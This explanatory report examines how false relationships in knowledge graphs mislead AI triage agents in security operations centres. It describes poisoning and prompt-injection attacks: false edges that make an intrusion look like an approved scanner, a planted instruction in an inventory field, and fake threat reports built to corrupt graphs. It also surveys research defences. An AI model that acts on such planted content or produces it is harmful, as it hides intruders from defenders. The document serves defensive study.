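# Poisoned knowledge graphs and false context in AI-enabled security operations

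## How security agents use stored relationships to reach decisions

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team, with its tools, that watches an organisation's computer systems, investigates alerts and responds to intrusions. Since 2025, large vendors have offered these teams agents to find out whether an alert matters. The agents are language models that choose and call tools in several steps. They depend heavily on stored relationships, such as which machine belongs to whom, which address the organisation has approved, or which malware uses which flaw. Many products keep these relationships in a knowledge graph, a store of entities and the typed relationships between them. If a relationship is false, the agent can reason well and still recommend the wrong thing. The false relationship may be an ordinary data error, or an attacker may have planted it where the agent would later retrieve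 it, which security researchers call poisoning.

### What a SOC does with an alert

Firewalls, intrusion detectors, operating systems and applications raise alerts when activity looks suspicious. *Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers* (Habibzadeh, Fevzi and Ebrahimi Atani, 2025) divides the work that follows into analysis and response. Analysis begins with triage, in which an analyst judges whether the alert is valid, how severe it is and what damage could follow, and discards false positives, which are alerts set off by harmless activity. Junior analysts do most of this and pass the harder cases to more experienced colleagues for investigation. Response means containing the intruder, removing their access and restoring the affected systems. Software carries out much of the response by following playbooks, which are predefined sequences of steps.

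Analysts can rarely judge an alert on its own. They compare it with threat intelligence (reports and data about attackers, their tools, their infrastructure and the flaws they exploit), records of how important the machine is, and lists of known vulnerabilities. A community post by Google Cloud describes an analyst who finds an unmistakably malicious string in the logs, then learns that it came from an outside firm the organisation had hired to test its defences. In *Grounding the AI SOC*, David Melamed of Torq, a company that sells SOC automation, describes two employees who have the same laptop and set off the same alert. One is a contractor with read-only access to marketing files, and the other is a finance director who can open the documents on a planned merger. Melamed argues, as a vendor, that agents need a graph of such context. In his example, much of the verdict can also depend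 on facts that are not in the alert.

Alert volume pushes SOCs towards automation. Habibzadeh and colleagues describe analysts who struggle to tell real threats from many false positives, which leads to burnout and high staff turnover. Melamed cites a 2025 survey by the SANS Institute, a security training body, in which 73% of teams named false positives as their biggest detection challenge.

### What agents now do there

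Google's agent for its Security Operations product automates much of the analyst's routine. By default it starts five minutes after an alert, so that late events can arrive, and an investigation takes 60 seconds on average, according to Google Cloud's *Triage alerts with the Triage Agent*. The agent first looks for signs that the activity is benign, and stops if it classes the alert as low risk. Otherwise it runs several lookups in parallel: it compares file hashes, addresses and domains with Google's threat intelligence, retrieves from a graph when each entity first and last appeared in the organisation and what it connects to, searches the network logs, and reconstructs which program launched which. It then plans further searches based on the results, and ends with a verdict of true or false positive, a confidence level and an explanation.

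Microsoft's counterpart also acts on the alert. According to Microsoft's documentation, the agent classifies an alert as a false positive and resolves it if it judges the alert to be a false alarm, but leaves the incident open for an analyst if it judges the alert malicious. A false fact that makes an attack look harmless can therefore lead the agent to close the case, whereas one that makes harmless activity look hostile sends the case to an analyst, who may notice the mistake. The agent tags the incident and records its reasons so that an analyst can check the decision later, but this review is not required.

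Verdicts can also trigger other software. In Google's product, a playbook can wait for the agent's verdict and confidence score, then use them to determine its next steps, according to Google Cloud's *Agentic Automation*. The trade publication TechInformed reports that analysts keep control of high-impact actions in this design, but that Google has not given detailed criteria for when containment needs human approval.

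It is hard to tell how many SOCs work this way. Dropzone AI, which sells such an agent, cites a 2025 estimate by the research firm Gartner of 1 to 5% market adoption. That figure is second-hand and probably out of date, because the products have developed quickly since. Microsoft introduced an agent for phishing reports in March 2025 and later announced its general availability. At the RSA Conference in 2026, the company extended the agent to identity and cloud alerts, an extension that its documentation still lists as a preview. In a testimonial on Torq's site, the security chief of the car retailer Carvana says Torq's agents handle all of the company's first-tier alerts. These sources are vendor pages and customer testimonials, so they establish that the products exist and that some firms rely on them heavily, but they are weak evidence of typical use.

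The evidence on quality has the same limits. Microsoft (2026) claims that its phishing agent identifies 6.5 times more malicious alerts than human analysts working alone. Google Cloud tests its agent by "verdict alignment," comparing the agent's verdict with that of a human expert who investigates the same alert. This is a sensible check on the agent's reasoning but a weak check on the facts it relies on, since an expert who reads the same false asset record may well reach the same false conclusion.

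### Graphs, queries and tool calls

A graph consists of nodes and edges. A node represents an entity, such as a laptop, an account, a file or a strain of malware, and an edge represents a relationship between two nodes. Microsoft's *Graph semantics overview* explains that both can have properties, such as a device's operating system or the date a relationship began. In an introduction to security graphs, Microsoft gives "user is-member-of group" and "device belongs-to user" as typical edges. A relationship written as subject, relation and object, such as (laptop 12, belongs to, Maria), is called a triple.

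A graph query is a pattern with a missing part. For example, the pattern (laptop 12, belongs to, ?) returns Maria. Longer patterns chain several edges, so a single query can find the laptop's owner, the groups she is in and the servers those groups are allowed to reach. An empty result means only that the graph holds no matching edge, and the relationship may still exist if nobody recorded it.

A language model cannot run a query by itself. In a tool call, the model writes a structured request that names a tool and supplies the arguments, a program outside the model executes the request, and the result is added to the text the model continues from. The result is often structured context, meaning records, fields and relationships rather than prose.

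Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in 2024, according to *MCP 2026 changes the rules* (Granados, 2026). MCP is an open standard for connecting agents to data stores, each pairing of which once needed its own connector. The project's site, Model Context Protocol, compares it to a USB-C port for AI applications. *AgenticCyOps* (Mitra, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes three parts: a host, clients and servers. The host is the application in which the agent runs, and it coordinates several clients. Each client keeps a connection to one server, and each server exposes tools. The July 2026 specification, Model Context Protocol (2026), describes these tools as "model-controlled", meaning that the model chooses which ones to use. It recommends a human in the loop but does not require any particular form of user interaction. MCP standardises the exchange, but whether a returned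 relationship is true depends on the store behind the server.

A research prototype shows these parts working together. Kurniawan, Ardian and colleagues, in *AgCyRAG*, built a system in which several agents answer an analyst's question from two graphs, one made from an organisation's logs and one holding public knowledge about attacks. In their worked case an analyst asks for suspicious activity by a user named Daryl, with the matching attack patterns and remedies. The decision path, meaning the chain of queries, returned facts and inferences that leads to the answer, runs as follows:

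1. A similarity search over the logs finds repeated failed logins by Daryl.
2. A second agent writes a query to the log graph, which returns both failed and successful logins by Daryl on a mail server.
3. A "reflection" agent decides that this evidence needs outside knowledge, and poses a follow-up question about attack patterns in which failures precede a success.
4. A further agent calls two tools through MCP. The first returns the techniques credential stuffing and password guessing, and the second returns the matching remedies, among them password policies.
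5. A last agent combines the findings into an answer.

Each query depends on the result of the previous one. If the log graph had linked the successful login to another user, the follow-up question and everything after it would have been different. The reflection agent evaluates whether the evidence is coherent, relevant and sufficient, but a false edge can meet all three criteria.

### The graphs an agent may consult

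Threat-intelligence graphs hold knowledge that many organisations share. The prototype by Kurniawan and colleagues uses a graph that combines public catalogues of software flaws, weakness types and attack techniques, so an agent can move from a symptom to a technique and then to a remedy. The prototype only reads this graph, whose content comes from elsewhere.

Asset and identity graphs describe the organisation itself. Google Cloud's *Entity Context Graph overview* describes one that Google builds from records the customer supplies (staff directories, inventories of machines, vulnerability scans), statistics Google computes from the customer's activity, and Google's threat intelligence. Software merges records that share an identifier, such as a host name, a network card's hardware address or an email address. For example, three records of the user "jdoe", from two login systems and a vulnerability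 scanner, become one profile with the attributes of all three. If merged records disagree on a field, the software uses the value with the latest start time.

Attack-path graphs show what an intruder could reach. Microsoft's Sentinel, a platform for collecting and analysing security data, connects assets, identities, activities and threat intelligence in a graph so that, in Microsoft's words, "defenders and AI agents" can reason over them. Agents can query the graph through MCP, using tools that are listed in Microsoft's documentation and still in preview. One tool takes an entity's name and traces the paths from it to critical assets, the "blast radius" of a compromise. Another lists the connections between two entities and determines whether an intruder could move along them. Agents use these tools to judge how urgent a case is, so if an edge is missing from the graph, a dangerous foothold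 can appear to lead nowhere.

Source-code graphs record which functions call which, and which outside packages a program depends on. An agent assessing a newly published flaw can use such a graph to judge whether the company's software ever reaches the faulty code.

Graphs of past cases are the newest kind and perhaps the most delicate. In Torq's product, every verdict, exception, override and escalation becomes its own node, which records who or what made the decision, the information they had and the outcome. Melamed presents this as a way to keep senior analysts' judgement after they leave, and says new alerts are triaged against the SOC's earlier decisions on similar ones. The same graph has edges such as "approved by" and "grants access to". An exception stored in such a graph leads the agent to expect something it would otherwise treat as hostile.

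### One alert, two answers

A hypothetical company has a build server, which compiles its source code into the software it ships. An intruder on that server could slip code into every copy of the product. The company also runs a vulnerability scanner, which probes its own machines for flaws and weak passwords, so the scanner's traffic looks much like an attack. One night, an alert reports that someone at the internal address 10.20.4.17 logged in to the build server after dozens of failed attempts across many accounts.

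The agent has two reasonable rules for logins of this kind. If they come from an approved scanner, they are expected. If they come from an internal machine that nobody can identify, an intruder probably controls that machine, and because the build server is at risk, the agent should recommend isolating the server from the network. To find out which rule applies, the agent queries the graph with the pattern (10.20.4.17, belongs to, ?).

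| Step | The graph has no matching edge | The graph has the edge "address belongs to approved scanner" |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | Many failed logins to the build server, then a success, from 10.20.4.17 | The same |
| Query | What does 10.20.4.17 belong to? | The same |
| Returned fact | None | Approved scanner |
| Inference | An unidentified machine is guessing passwords and has got in | The scanner is testing passwords, as it should |
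| Recommendation | Isolate the build server | Close the alert as benign |

The alert, the query and the rules are identical in both columns. Only the returned fact differs, and it turns the recommendation round.

Suppose that 10.20.4.17 is actually a laptop that an intruder controls, but the graph still contains the edge. The agent follows the right-hand column and closes the alert. Its inferences are sound given what the graph returned, because approved scanners do test passwords and their logins do not call for isolating a server. A supervisor who reads the agent's explanation finds no flaw in the reasoning, because the error is in a premise. A more capable model might not help, since it would draw the same conclusion from the same fact, perhaps with more confidence.

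A missing edge can cause the opposite error. If the address belongs to the scanner but the graph doesn't record that relationship, the agent follows the left-hand column and recommends cutting off a healthy build server, which stops the company's releases until someone restores it. An attacker who wants disruption could gain as much by deleting a true edge as another attacker gains by adding a false one.

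A careful agent could look beyond a single edge and check whether a scan was due that night, whether the machine's host name matches the scanner's, or what happened after the successful login. Google's agent, for example, runs several lookups in parallel. A single edge decides the case only when the other evidence is missing or fits the false story, or when the agent stops early. Stopping early is normal for these products because most alerts are harmless and deep investigation takes time and money.

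### False facts and false instructions

An attacker who wants the alert closed could also try prompt injection, which means placing instructions in material the model reads so that the model follows them. If the address's record in the asset inventory has a free-text description field, the attacker might fill it with a directive to close any alert about this machine. If that works, the agent abandons its task and follows the directive. The false edge, by contrast, contains no instruction, and the agent carries out its proper task with its proper rules. Mitra and colleagues similarly distinguish prompt injection, which exploits how an agent interprets its input, from memory poisoning, which corrupts its reasoning with false or outdated information.

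Prompt injection and false facts require different defences. A filter against prompt injection can look for text that addresses the model or tries to direct it, which is out of place in an asset inventory. A false triple such as (10.20.4.17, belongs to, approved scanner) looks just like the thousands of true triples around it, so its wording can't reveal that it is false. Detecting it requires a comparison with something outside the triple, such as the scanner's real configuration or a record of who added the edge. The two attacks can also be combined. One planted note may contain both the false fact that the address is the scanner and an instruction to ignore its alerts. A filter that removes the instruction could leave the false fact in place.

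SOC agents face both dangers more than most agents because, as Mitra and colleagues point out, they routinely process artefacts that attackers made and gather intelligence that attackers have a direct incentive to corrupt. Mitra and colleagues add that a compromised SOC agent not only malfunctions but also shields the intruder from the system meant to find them.

### Where the falsehood can enter

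The scanner edge has a history before the agent retrieves it, and it can become false at several points along the way.

A stored relationship may be wrong at the source. Someone may mistype an address in the machine inventory, or an intruder with access to the inventory may add a false entry. Threat intelligence often comes from a public source, such as a report or a shared feed to which outsiders can contribute. The graph then reproduces a falsehood already in the document or database.

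Software can also create a false edge from true records when it builds the graph. If the scanner's record and the laptop's record share an identifier, perhaps because the laptop has taken over a host name that the scanner once used, a merging rule like the one in Google's graph may join them into one entity. The rule that the latest value wins is sensible when addresses change hands, but it also lets whoever wrote last set the value. Errors can also arise when a language model extracts the edges from text, because the model may misread a sentence. GraphRAG works this way, building a graph from documents and retrieving parts of it to answer questions.

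Someone with permission to write to the stored graph can skip all of this and add, alter or delete the edge directly. The agent then gets the wrong answer even though the inventory is correct and the construction software works as intended.

Live evidence, the logs and alerts that the agent reads during an investigation, can also mislead it, because the intruder's activity produces part of that evidence. A program can identify itself to a server by the scanner's name, and the log will record that name. Such evidence can also feed back into the graph. Google Cloud uses ordinary activity to calculate how common a domain, file or address is within the organisation, on the reasoning that more popular entities generally pose less risk. Traffic that an intruder generates also counts towards that figure.

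The last way false context can enter an agent's decisions is through saved findings, the conclusions that agents and analysts store for later use. Microsoft lets analysts correct its agent's verdicts on email alerts and save the correction as a "lesson", which the agent then applies to similar alerts as supporting evidence. A new lesson goes through basic checks, including whether it conflicts with earlier feedback. If the earlier lesson is false, that check could count against the correction. In the scanner case, the agent that closed the alert may save its verdict that logins from 10.20.4.17 are benign, then use it as a precedent for the next night's alert. Even if an administrator has deleted the false edge by then, the agent can still close the new alert based on its own earlier conclusion.

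## Wrong relationships that arise without an attacker

A graph can contain the false scanner edge even if nobody planted it. Records go out of date, software wrongly merges or splits entities, vulnerability databases list conflicting names and versions, and language models misread reports. Researchers and auditors have measured most of these errors. Some error rates are high enough that an agent following several relationships in a row is likely to encounter a false one.

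### Stale owners and reassigned addresses

The edge (laptop 12, belongs to, Maria) becomes false when Maria returns the laptop, unless someone updates the record. The NARA Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of NARA's Information Technology Inventory* (2026) examined the US National Archives' full hardware inventory of more than 25,000 records. It found that 78% named no user and over 2,500 lacked an asset tag, the identifier that ties a record to a physical device. Some devices were still assigned to former employees. It traces the bad data to a contractor who left in 2022 and handed over an incomplete export, which the agency loaded without a timely check.

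An outdated owner field is probably more dangerous to an agent than a blank one, because the agent can tell that a blank field is missing information but may accept a former employee's name as correct. If that person's old laptop starts copying files at night, the agent may judge the activity by the former employee's role and permissions.

Network addresses can be reassigned much faster than laptops. The two-month study *On the Dynamics of IP Address Allocation and Availability of End-Hosts* (2010) found that over 60% of hosts kept a single address, but some of the others changed theirs regularly, with a median period of 24 hours. How long a subscriber keeps an address depends heavily on the operator. *Beyond Counting* (2016) describes one pool in which subscribers could hold an address for at most a day and another in which they held it for very long periods. Both studies are old and cover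 public addresses. Administrators set the lease times on a company's internal network, so these figures suggest the possible range rather than the rate a SOC should expect.

Cloud providers also recycle addresses. *A Multi-Cloud View of Internet Background Radiation* (2026) recorded unsolicited traffic to rented cloud machines and found that some of it was meant for earlier tenants. Suppose a company's graph links a cloud address to its backup supplier, and the supplier later gives the address up. If the graph still has that link when an intruder rents the address, stolen files sent there look like a backup.

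Edges that mark an address as malicious also become outdated. According to *A Decade of Mal-Activity Reporting* (2019), 97.7% of reported addresses stop their malicious activity within two weeks. Keeping addresses on a blocklist for longer means still flagging machines that were infected only briefly, but removing them early means missing the minority that become malicious again.

Melamed argues that each fact should record both when it was true in the world and when it was added to the graph. An agent can then reconstruct what was true at the time of the alert, and a temporary exception expires on its end date without anyone deleting it. This works less well for an address lease that may end at any time, because the graph stays wrong until it is updated. In Torq's product, the update takes seconds if the source streams its changes and otherwise waits for the next scheduled comparison.

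### Merged and split entities

Graph-building software has to decide whether two records describe the same thing, and an IP address is a poor basis for that decision. Giotsas and Fayed point out in the Cloudflare post *One IP address, many users* that one address may now represent hundreds or even thousands of users, because internet providers and proxy services share addresses among customers. An agent that attaches all activity from such an address to one node treats many people's behaviour as one person's. The problem extends beyond home connections. *Detecting and Characterizing Massively Shared IP Addresses* (2026) attributes 14 to 16% of this heavily shared traffic to cloud providers.

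Threat group names cause the same difficulty, since each security company invents its own. *BEACON* (Li, Cui and colleagues, 2026) opens with the example of a single campaign whose perpetrator appears in three reports as Cl0p, Clop and Graceful Spider. Similar spelling is also an unreliable guide, because APT41 is the same group as Brass Typhoon but a different group from APT40.

The threat-graph builder *MCPThreatHive* (2026) shows how name matching can go wrong. It first looks for identical names, then scores pairs by dividing the number of three-character fragments they share by the number of distinct fragments in the two names. It sends pairs that score from 0.50 up to 0.75 to a language model, which decides whether they match. APT41 and APT40 are separate groups, but their names share two of four distinct fragments (APT and PT4, but not T41 or T40), so they score 0.50 and the decision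 is left to the model. APT41 and Brass Typhoon are the same group, but the names have no fragment in common and score 0, so this comparison gives no sign of the connection.

Li and colleagues tested several methods on 220 links between names that simple rules could not match. They measured precision (the share of proposed links that are right) and recall (the share of true links found). Comparing names by learned similarity of meaning gave 56% precision and 52% recall. A method in which a language model picked the best match among candidates reached 75% recall but only 40% precision, because it merged nearly everything. Their system, BEACON, also compares the attack techniques attached to each name, and reached 95% precision and 71% recall. All the methods started from entities that human experts had marked, so a full pipeline would add extraction errors to these matching errors.

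BEACON's remaining errors are mostly missed merges, which leave one entity split across nodes and are about ten times as common as false merges. If an agent asks which flaws Graceful Spider exploits and the graph stores most of them under Cl0p, the agent gets an incomplete list and may rate the company as safe. False merges can mislead just as badly. BEACON joined Storm-1175 to Storm-0506, two different groups, and an agent using that node would search the network for the wrong group's tools.

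### Products and their known flaws

To learn whether a published flaw affects the build server, an agent follows an edge from the installed software to a vulnerability record. Each publicly disclosed flaw has an identifier in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) system, and the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) adds which products it affects. *A Ground-Truth-Based Evaluation of Vulnerability Detection Across Multiple Ecosystems* (Mandl, Mandl and colleagues, 2026) explains why this edge is often ambiguous. The NVD lists products by vendor and product name, in a format called CPE, but developers install packages under the names used in each programming language's registry. Many packages have no clear CPE counterpart, so matching software may miss a flaw or attach it to the wrong component.

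*VulCPE* (2025) reports inconsistencies in about 50% of vendor names in the CPE data and 46% in CVEdetails, another vulnerability database. It also counts 8,490 discrepancies among 158,888 products. Most are formatting differences that software can normalise. Misspellings and acronyms are less common, but they take more effort to verify and are more likely to cause errors in later steps.

Version numbers are another source of error. If a flaw affects every version before 1.4.0, a server running the trial release 1.4.0-alpha.1 is vulnerable under the usual numbering rules, because a trial release precedes the final one. But Mandl and colleagues note that some tools include trial releases in the affected range, while others ignore them unless the advisory lists them. Two tools can therefore read the same advisory and write opposite edges for the same server. The source databases also disagree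 with each other. *A Survey on Vulnerability Prioritization* (2025) cites work in which the affected versions matched between CVE and NVD for only a fraction of entries.

### Relationships misread from reports

Much threat intelligence arrives as prose, and language models extract the graph's edges from it. Qian (2026), in *From Unreliable to Usable*, had two inexpensive recent models list the threat groups, vulnerabilities and attack techniques in 315 incident reports. On the test reports, the models found 81 to 98% of the items in the reference annotations, but only 6 to 34% of what they listed matched them. One model produced about 15 vulnerability mentions per report, while the annotations had at most two. A flagship model showed the same pattern.

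Qian estimates that only 1.2% of the models' errors had no basis in the report, while 65.6% were background mentions. For example, a report may mention a flaw that the group exploited years ago, and the model ties it to the current incident. An agent that retrieves that edge may close the case because the company patched the flaw long ago. Another 19.9% of the errors were relevant to the incident but missing from the annotations, which list only the main entities, so the precision figures are somewhat too low. Language models, not people, sorted the errors into these categories, which is a weakness of the preprint.

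Storing the model's stated confidence with each edge would help little. The models' stated confidence averaged 80 to 90% or more, but their actual accuracy was 5 to 32%. Counting how often an answer recurs over five attempts works better for deciding what a person should review first. In Qian's simulation, reviewing the top 20% of vulnerability candidates ranked this way would have captured 96% of the correct ones. But a model may misread the same sentence all five times, so a recurring answer can still be wrong.

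Complete triples are harder to extract correctly than names, because the subject, relation and object must all be right. In *Ranked by the Matcher*, Hakim and Song (2026) ran their own extraction pipeline over 149 reports and measured a precision of 0.53 and a recall of 0.43. When they ignored the relation and checked only the two entities, precision rose to 0.60 and recall to 0.48. Some triples came out backwards, and the pipeline's checking rules swapped subject and object 58 times. The same rules flagged only 75 of the 600 entities whose type differed from the annotation. Li and colleagues report a similar precision, 0.59, for BEACON's edges between entities such as threat groups and attack techniques.

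These scores depend on what counts as a match. For example, if the annotation reads (APT29, deployed, Cobalt Strike Beacon), some rules might accept (APT29, uses, Cobalt Strike) and others might reject it. Hakim and Song scored one fixed set of triples under seven matching rules and got F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, from 0.16 to 0.70. When a buyer compares two products' published scores, the difference may therefore come from the scoring rules. Scores also depend on report length. In *CTI-HAL* (2025), the same model scored 77% on short reports and 61% on long ones.

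Some builders also add edges that no report contains. *TACTIC-KG* (2026) notes that many systems favour connected graphs, although a report may not describe a complete attack chain. Hakim and Song's pipeline, for instance, has the model predict extra links when a report's graph has disconnected parts. A predicted link can be plausible and pass automatic checks without any support in the report.

### Missing edges

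A recall of 0.43 means that more than half of the annotated relationships never reach the graph. An agent that queries one of them gets an empty result and may conclude that no link exists, rather than that none is recorded. That conclusion is safe only if someone keeps the record of links complete, which organisations often fail to do even for their own systems.

In February 2023, ransomware hit a US Marshals Service system that contained 15 terabytes of sensitive law-enforcement data. The system had bypassed the agency's IT governance for over a decade. The Justice Department then ordered all its components to certify their inventories, and ten found systems they had never recorded. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the Department of Justice's Information System Inventory Management* (2026) examined 21 inventory records and found only one that met every requirement. The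 auditors chose the sample by risk and considered many of the defects minor, so the result can't be used to estimate how many of the department's records are seriously wrong. The department's quarterly checks also leave out over 60% of its systems. An agent that uses such an inventory to find out what a compromised machine can reach may miss the most sensitive system nearby and rate the alert as minor.

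Cleaning a graph can also create gaps. Hakim and Song applied fixed rules that reject triples with faults such as impossible combinations of entity types. Of the triples removed, 31 to 47% were correct for the four models they used through hosted services, and 55 to 69% for three smaller models on their own hardware. They had developed the rules on the output of stronger models, and the smaller models labelled entity types more loosely even when the fact was right.

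### How errors grow along a path

An agent's answer often depends on several edges. In the case of a suspicious user named Daryl, the prototype by Kurniawan and colleagues had to connect Daryl to a login, the login to a server, the login pattern to an attack technique, and the technique to a remedy. A language-model tool had built the log graph from raw logs, so extraction errors could also affect the first two links.

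Suppose that each edge is right with probability 0.97 and that errors are independent. A path of *n* edges is then entirely right with probability 0.97ⁿ. For four edges:

0.97⁴ ≈ 0.885

About one path in nine therefore contains a false edge. With eight edges, the probability that the whole path is right falls to 0.78. For 95% of four-edge paths to be right, each edge must be right with probability 0.987. At 0.59, the precision that Li and colleagues measured for one type of extracted edge, a two-edge path would be right about 35% of the time and a four-edge path 12%. These figures apply only to the paths. A false edge doesn't always change the agent's recommendation, because the agent may have other evidence.

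The 0.97 figure is only an illustration, and real errors are seldom independent. In *Risks of uncertainty propagation in AI-augmented security pipelines*, Mezzi, Papotti and colleagues (2024) built a simulator to estimate how errors spread through chains of AI components, because they found no earlier work that had done this. Their policy recommendations concern aviation, and a SOC would need error rates from its own graph.

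Correlated errors can make the average path more reliable. If all four edges of a path come from one record and fail together, the path is right with probability 0.97. If errors never coincide on a path, the probability is 1 − 4 × 0.03 = 0.88. Independent errors give 0.885, which is close to the worst case. But correlation can also concentrate errors in one part of the graph. If the 3% of false edges all describe one branch office whose updates stopped arriving, every path through that office is wrong, even though a random check of the graph still finds 97% of edges correct.

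Correlated errors also weaken cross-checks. Two independent sources that are each wrong 3% of the time are both wrong in 0.09% of cases, but if the second copies the first, both are wrong in 3% of cases and their agreement adds no evidence. Vulnerability data carries this risk because so much of it comes from the same sources. *A Survey on Vulnerability Prioritization* found that 70 of 82 studies relied on standard databases such as CVE and NVD.

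### The scanner's old address

Suppose the company moved its vulnerability scanner to a new address, 10.20.4.60, last week. The network then assigned the old address, 10.20.4.17, to an employee's laptop. The machine inventory updates the graph once a month, so the graph still contains the edge (10.20.4.17, belongs to, approved scanner).

An intruder who controls the laptop guesses passwords until one opens the build server. The agent looks up the laptop's address, which the graph still lists as "approved scanner", and closes the alert. The next night, the real scanner tests the same server from 10.20.4.60. The graph has no edge for that address, so the agent concludes that an unidentified machine has got in and recommends isolating the server. Both mistakes happen because the graph was updated late, leaving an edge that was true when someone recorded it but is now false.

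The agent would give the same explanation for the first night if the intruder had written the edge, because it retrieves the same triple either way. To find out how the edge became false, an investigator has to look at its history and the edges around it.

### Telling error from attack

Accidental errors usually occur regardless of who benefits, whereas planted edges should cluster where they help someone. Some accidents hide an intrusion, others raise a false alarm, and most concern machines that nobody is attacking. In a graph with 3,000 accidental errors and three planted edges, only about one false edge in 1,000 is planted. But if only three of the accidental errors and all three planted edges label an ordinary machine as an approved scanner, half of the false scanner edges are planted. An investigator should therefore compare a suspicious edge with others that would have the same effect,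 because the graph's overall error rate is a poor guide to whether that edge was planted.

An edge's age also helps distinguish stale data from planted data. A stale edge was once true, so old records should confirm it, for example by showing that the scanner used 10.20.4.17 until last week. An edge that appeared two days before the intrusion and matches no earlier state of the network is more suspicious. But an intruder can plant an edge months ahead, and a new edge that was never true may be a typing mistake.

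A shared faulty feed often leaves a recognisable pattern. If every address in the branch office went stale on the same date, a broken import is a better explanation for the scanner edge than an intruder. A broken import is a weaker explanation if only one edge is false among hundreds from that import. But an attacker who controls the feed can corrupt many edges at once and make the damage look like a fault.

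These signs come from reasoning about how errors arise, and they can't settle every case. Even if the edge has an innocent cause, the alert may be real. An intruder who can read the inventory could find an address that the company once trusted and take it over without changing the graph. The SOC would then correct an ordinary stale record and still have an intruder on the build server.

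## Poisoning threat-intelligence graphs through public sources

An attacker without access to a company's records can still publish a false report online and wait for it to be added to the company's threat-intelligence graph. Researchers have tested parts of this attack since 2021, first with machine-written reports and later with false facts chosen mathematically to change a graph's answers.

### Why the graph takes in open reports

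Li and colleagues point out that security companies publish reports independently and continuously. According to *Preventing Poisoning Attacks on AI based Threat Intelligence Systems* (2018), information about new vulnerabilities appears on non-traditional sources before it reaches official ones such as the National Vulnerability Database. A SOC that waits for official confirmation therefore leaves its agent without this information while attackers are already exploiting the flaw.

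Poisoning is also easier when the topic is new. Jia, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) note in *AuthRank* that a collection may hold little information about an emerging threat, so a false document about it competes with few others when a system searches for that threat.

Suppose an intruder registers a domain for a future malware campaign and claims in a blog post that the domain delivers updates for a browser extension. The company's software collects the post. A language model identifies the domain and the extension as entities and extracts the triple (domain, delivers updates for, extension). Other software converts the triple into the graph's format and attaches it to the domain's node. When the build server contacts the domain months later, the agent queries the graph and gets an answer that makes the traffic look routine.

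The model correctly extracted the claims in a false report, unlike the models in Section 2, which made errors when extracting from true ones. A more accurate extractor would therefore make this attack more reliable.

Checking the format of entries doesn't help much to catch false ones. Many threat-intelligence graphs use STIX, a standard that *Coherence by Construction* (Fahim and Hossain, 2026) describes as a set of typed objects joined by typed, directed relationships. The paper's software accepts a relationship only if STIX allows that verb between those two types of object. Such a rule would reject a claim that a vulnerability "uses" a threat group, but it would accept a false claim that a real group uses a real piece of malware.

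False information can also come from an honest publisher. *ARBITRA* (Jin and Shin, 2026) cites the Olympic Destroyer malware of 2018, which its makers built to resemble the Lazarus Group's work. An analyst fooled by the resemblance would publish a false attribution, and the graph would record it as coming from a trusted source.

### Fake reports written by machine

The review *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026) treats a 2021 experiment by Ranade and colleagues as pivotal. Ranade's team trained GPT-2, a small language model by today's standards, on security news, vulnerability records and reports about threat groups. They then gave it the opening sentence of a real text and let it write the rest. In one case it described APT41, a Chinese group, as Russian and based in Moscow.

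Ten security professionals, with an average of 15 years' experience, each labelled 28 real and 28 generated texts as true or fake. They accepted 220 of the 280 generated samples as true (79%), compared with 206 of the 280 real ones (74%). Overall they were right 47.5% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. However, they were not allowed to use search engines or other outside sources, whereas an analyst at work could look up where APT41 is based. The result shows that a text's style is a poor guide to whether it is true, but it is weaker evidence about whether an analyst with normal tools would be fooled.

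Ranade and colleagues also fed a generated text about the SolarWinds intrusion, a 2020 attack through a software supplier, into a system that builds security graphs. The system extracted "clicks an icon" as an attack technique and linked it to SolarWinds. A query for campaigns that use this technique then returned SolarWinds, and a query about SolarWinds returned a mix of true and false techniques. This single example shows that such poisoning is possible but doesn't measure how often it works. The false technique is also nearly meaningless, and a competent attacker would choose a more useful one.

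Later work supports the finding about human readers. *Can LLM-Generated Misinformation Be Detected* also examined generated threat intelligence and, according to Jia and colleagues, concluded that people cannot tell it from real reports, whatever their background.

### Tests on newer pipelines

Jia and colleagues tested fake reports on a pipeline in which a language model retrieves passages and answers from them. In one test, they planted a single blog post that called an attacker's domain benign. The collection held about 300 excerpts from security companies, news and reference sites, none of which mentioned the domain. When asked about the domain, the pipeline answered that it was benign.

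The post also advised readers to suppress alerts about the domain, but the pipeline's answer relied instead on three factual claims that an investigation had found the domain harmless, that no scanner flagged it, and that it had no links to known attackers. A claim that no scanner flags a domain may be true, because scanners have little basis for flagging a domain that nobody has used yet.

Their defence, AuthRank, scores each document by how much later documents appear to build on it, with adjustments for age and for the author's earlier work. With the scores added, the model answered that it did not know whether the domain was malicious. The researchers also tested five questions about known threat groups, planting ten false passages for each. The pipeline answered four correctly. For the fifth, it retrieved only false passages and declined to answer.

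Jia and colleagues call these cases illustrative rather than statistically meaningful. They also acknowledge that a genuine first report by an unknown author gets a low score, but they did not measure how often this would suppress a true warning. This omission matters because early warnings are the reason to read open sources. Their pipeline retrieves passages of text, so they tested how a false report leads to a false answer, but not how reports are converted into triples.

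Jin and Shin tested the conversion more directly. Their system labels each report with entries from ATT&CK, MITRE's public catalogue of attacker techniques, groups and software. They altered reports by adding conflicting statements about techniques, mixing in passages from unrelated reports, and rewording the phrases that reveal a technique. The first two changes can make an extractor record techniques that the incident did not involve, and the third can make it miss real ones.

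In ARBITRA, several language models read the whole report and propose labels. The system accepts unanimous proposals. For each disputed label, the models write arguments for and against it, based on the report's text, and a formula combines the strengths of the arguments into a decision. Across the altered reports, ARBITRA lost roughly half as much precision on average as the frontier models that Jin and Shin compared it with. Those models included GPT-5.5, so the problem persists in recent models.

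This defence suits a true report to which someone has added false claims, because the rest of the text contradicts them. A report that is false but consistent throughout, like the fake blog post about the domain, has no such contradictions for the models to detect.

### Answering a query with embeddings

*On the Security Risks of Knowledge Graph Reasoning* (Xi, Du and colleagues, 2023) describes ROAR, the most detailed attack on threat-intelligence graphs. ROAR targets systems that calculate answers to queries rather than follow stored edges.

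Such a system gives every entity an embedding, a list of numbers that acts as its position in a space. Training arranges the positions so that each type of relation corresponds to a movement through the space. If the system starts at a piece of malware and applies the movement for "mitigated by", it should land near the right remedy, even if nobody recorded that edge. Embeddings are useful for this reason and for speed, since the time needed for exact matching tends to grow exponentially with the size of the query.

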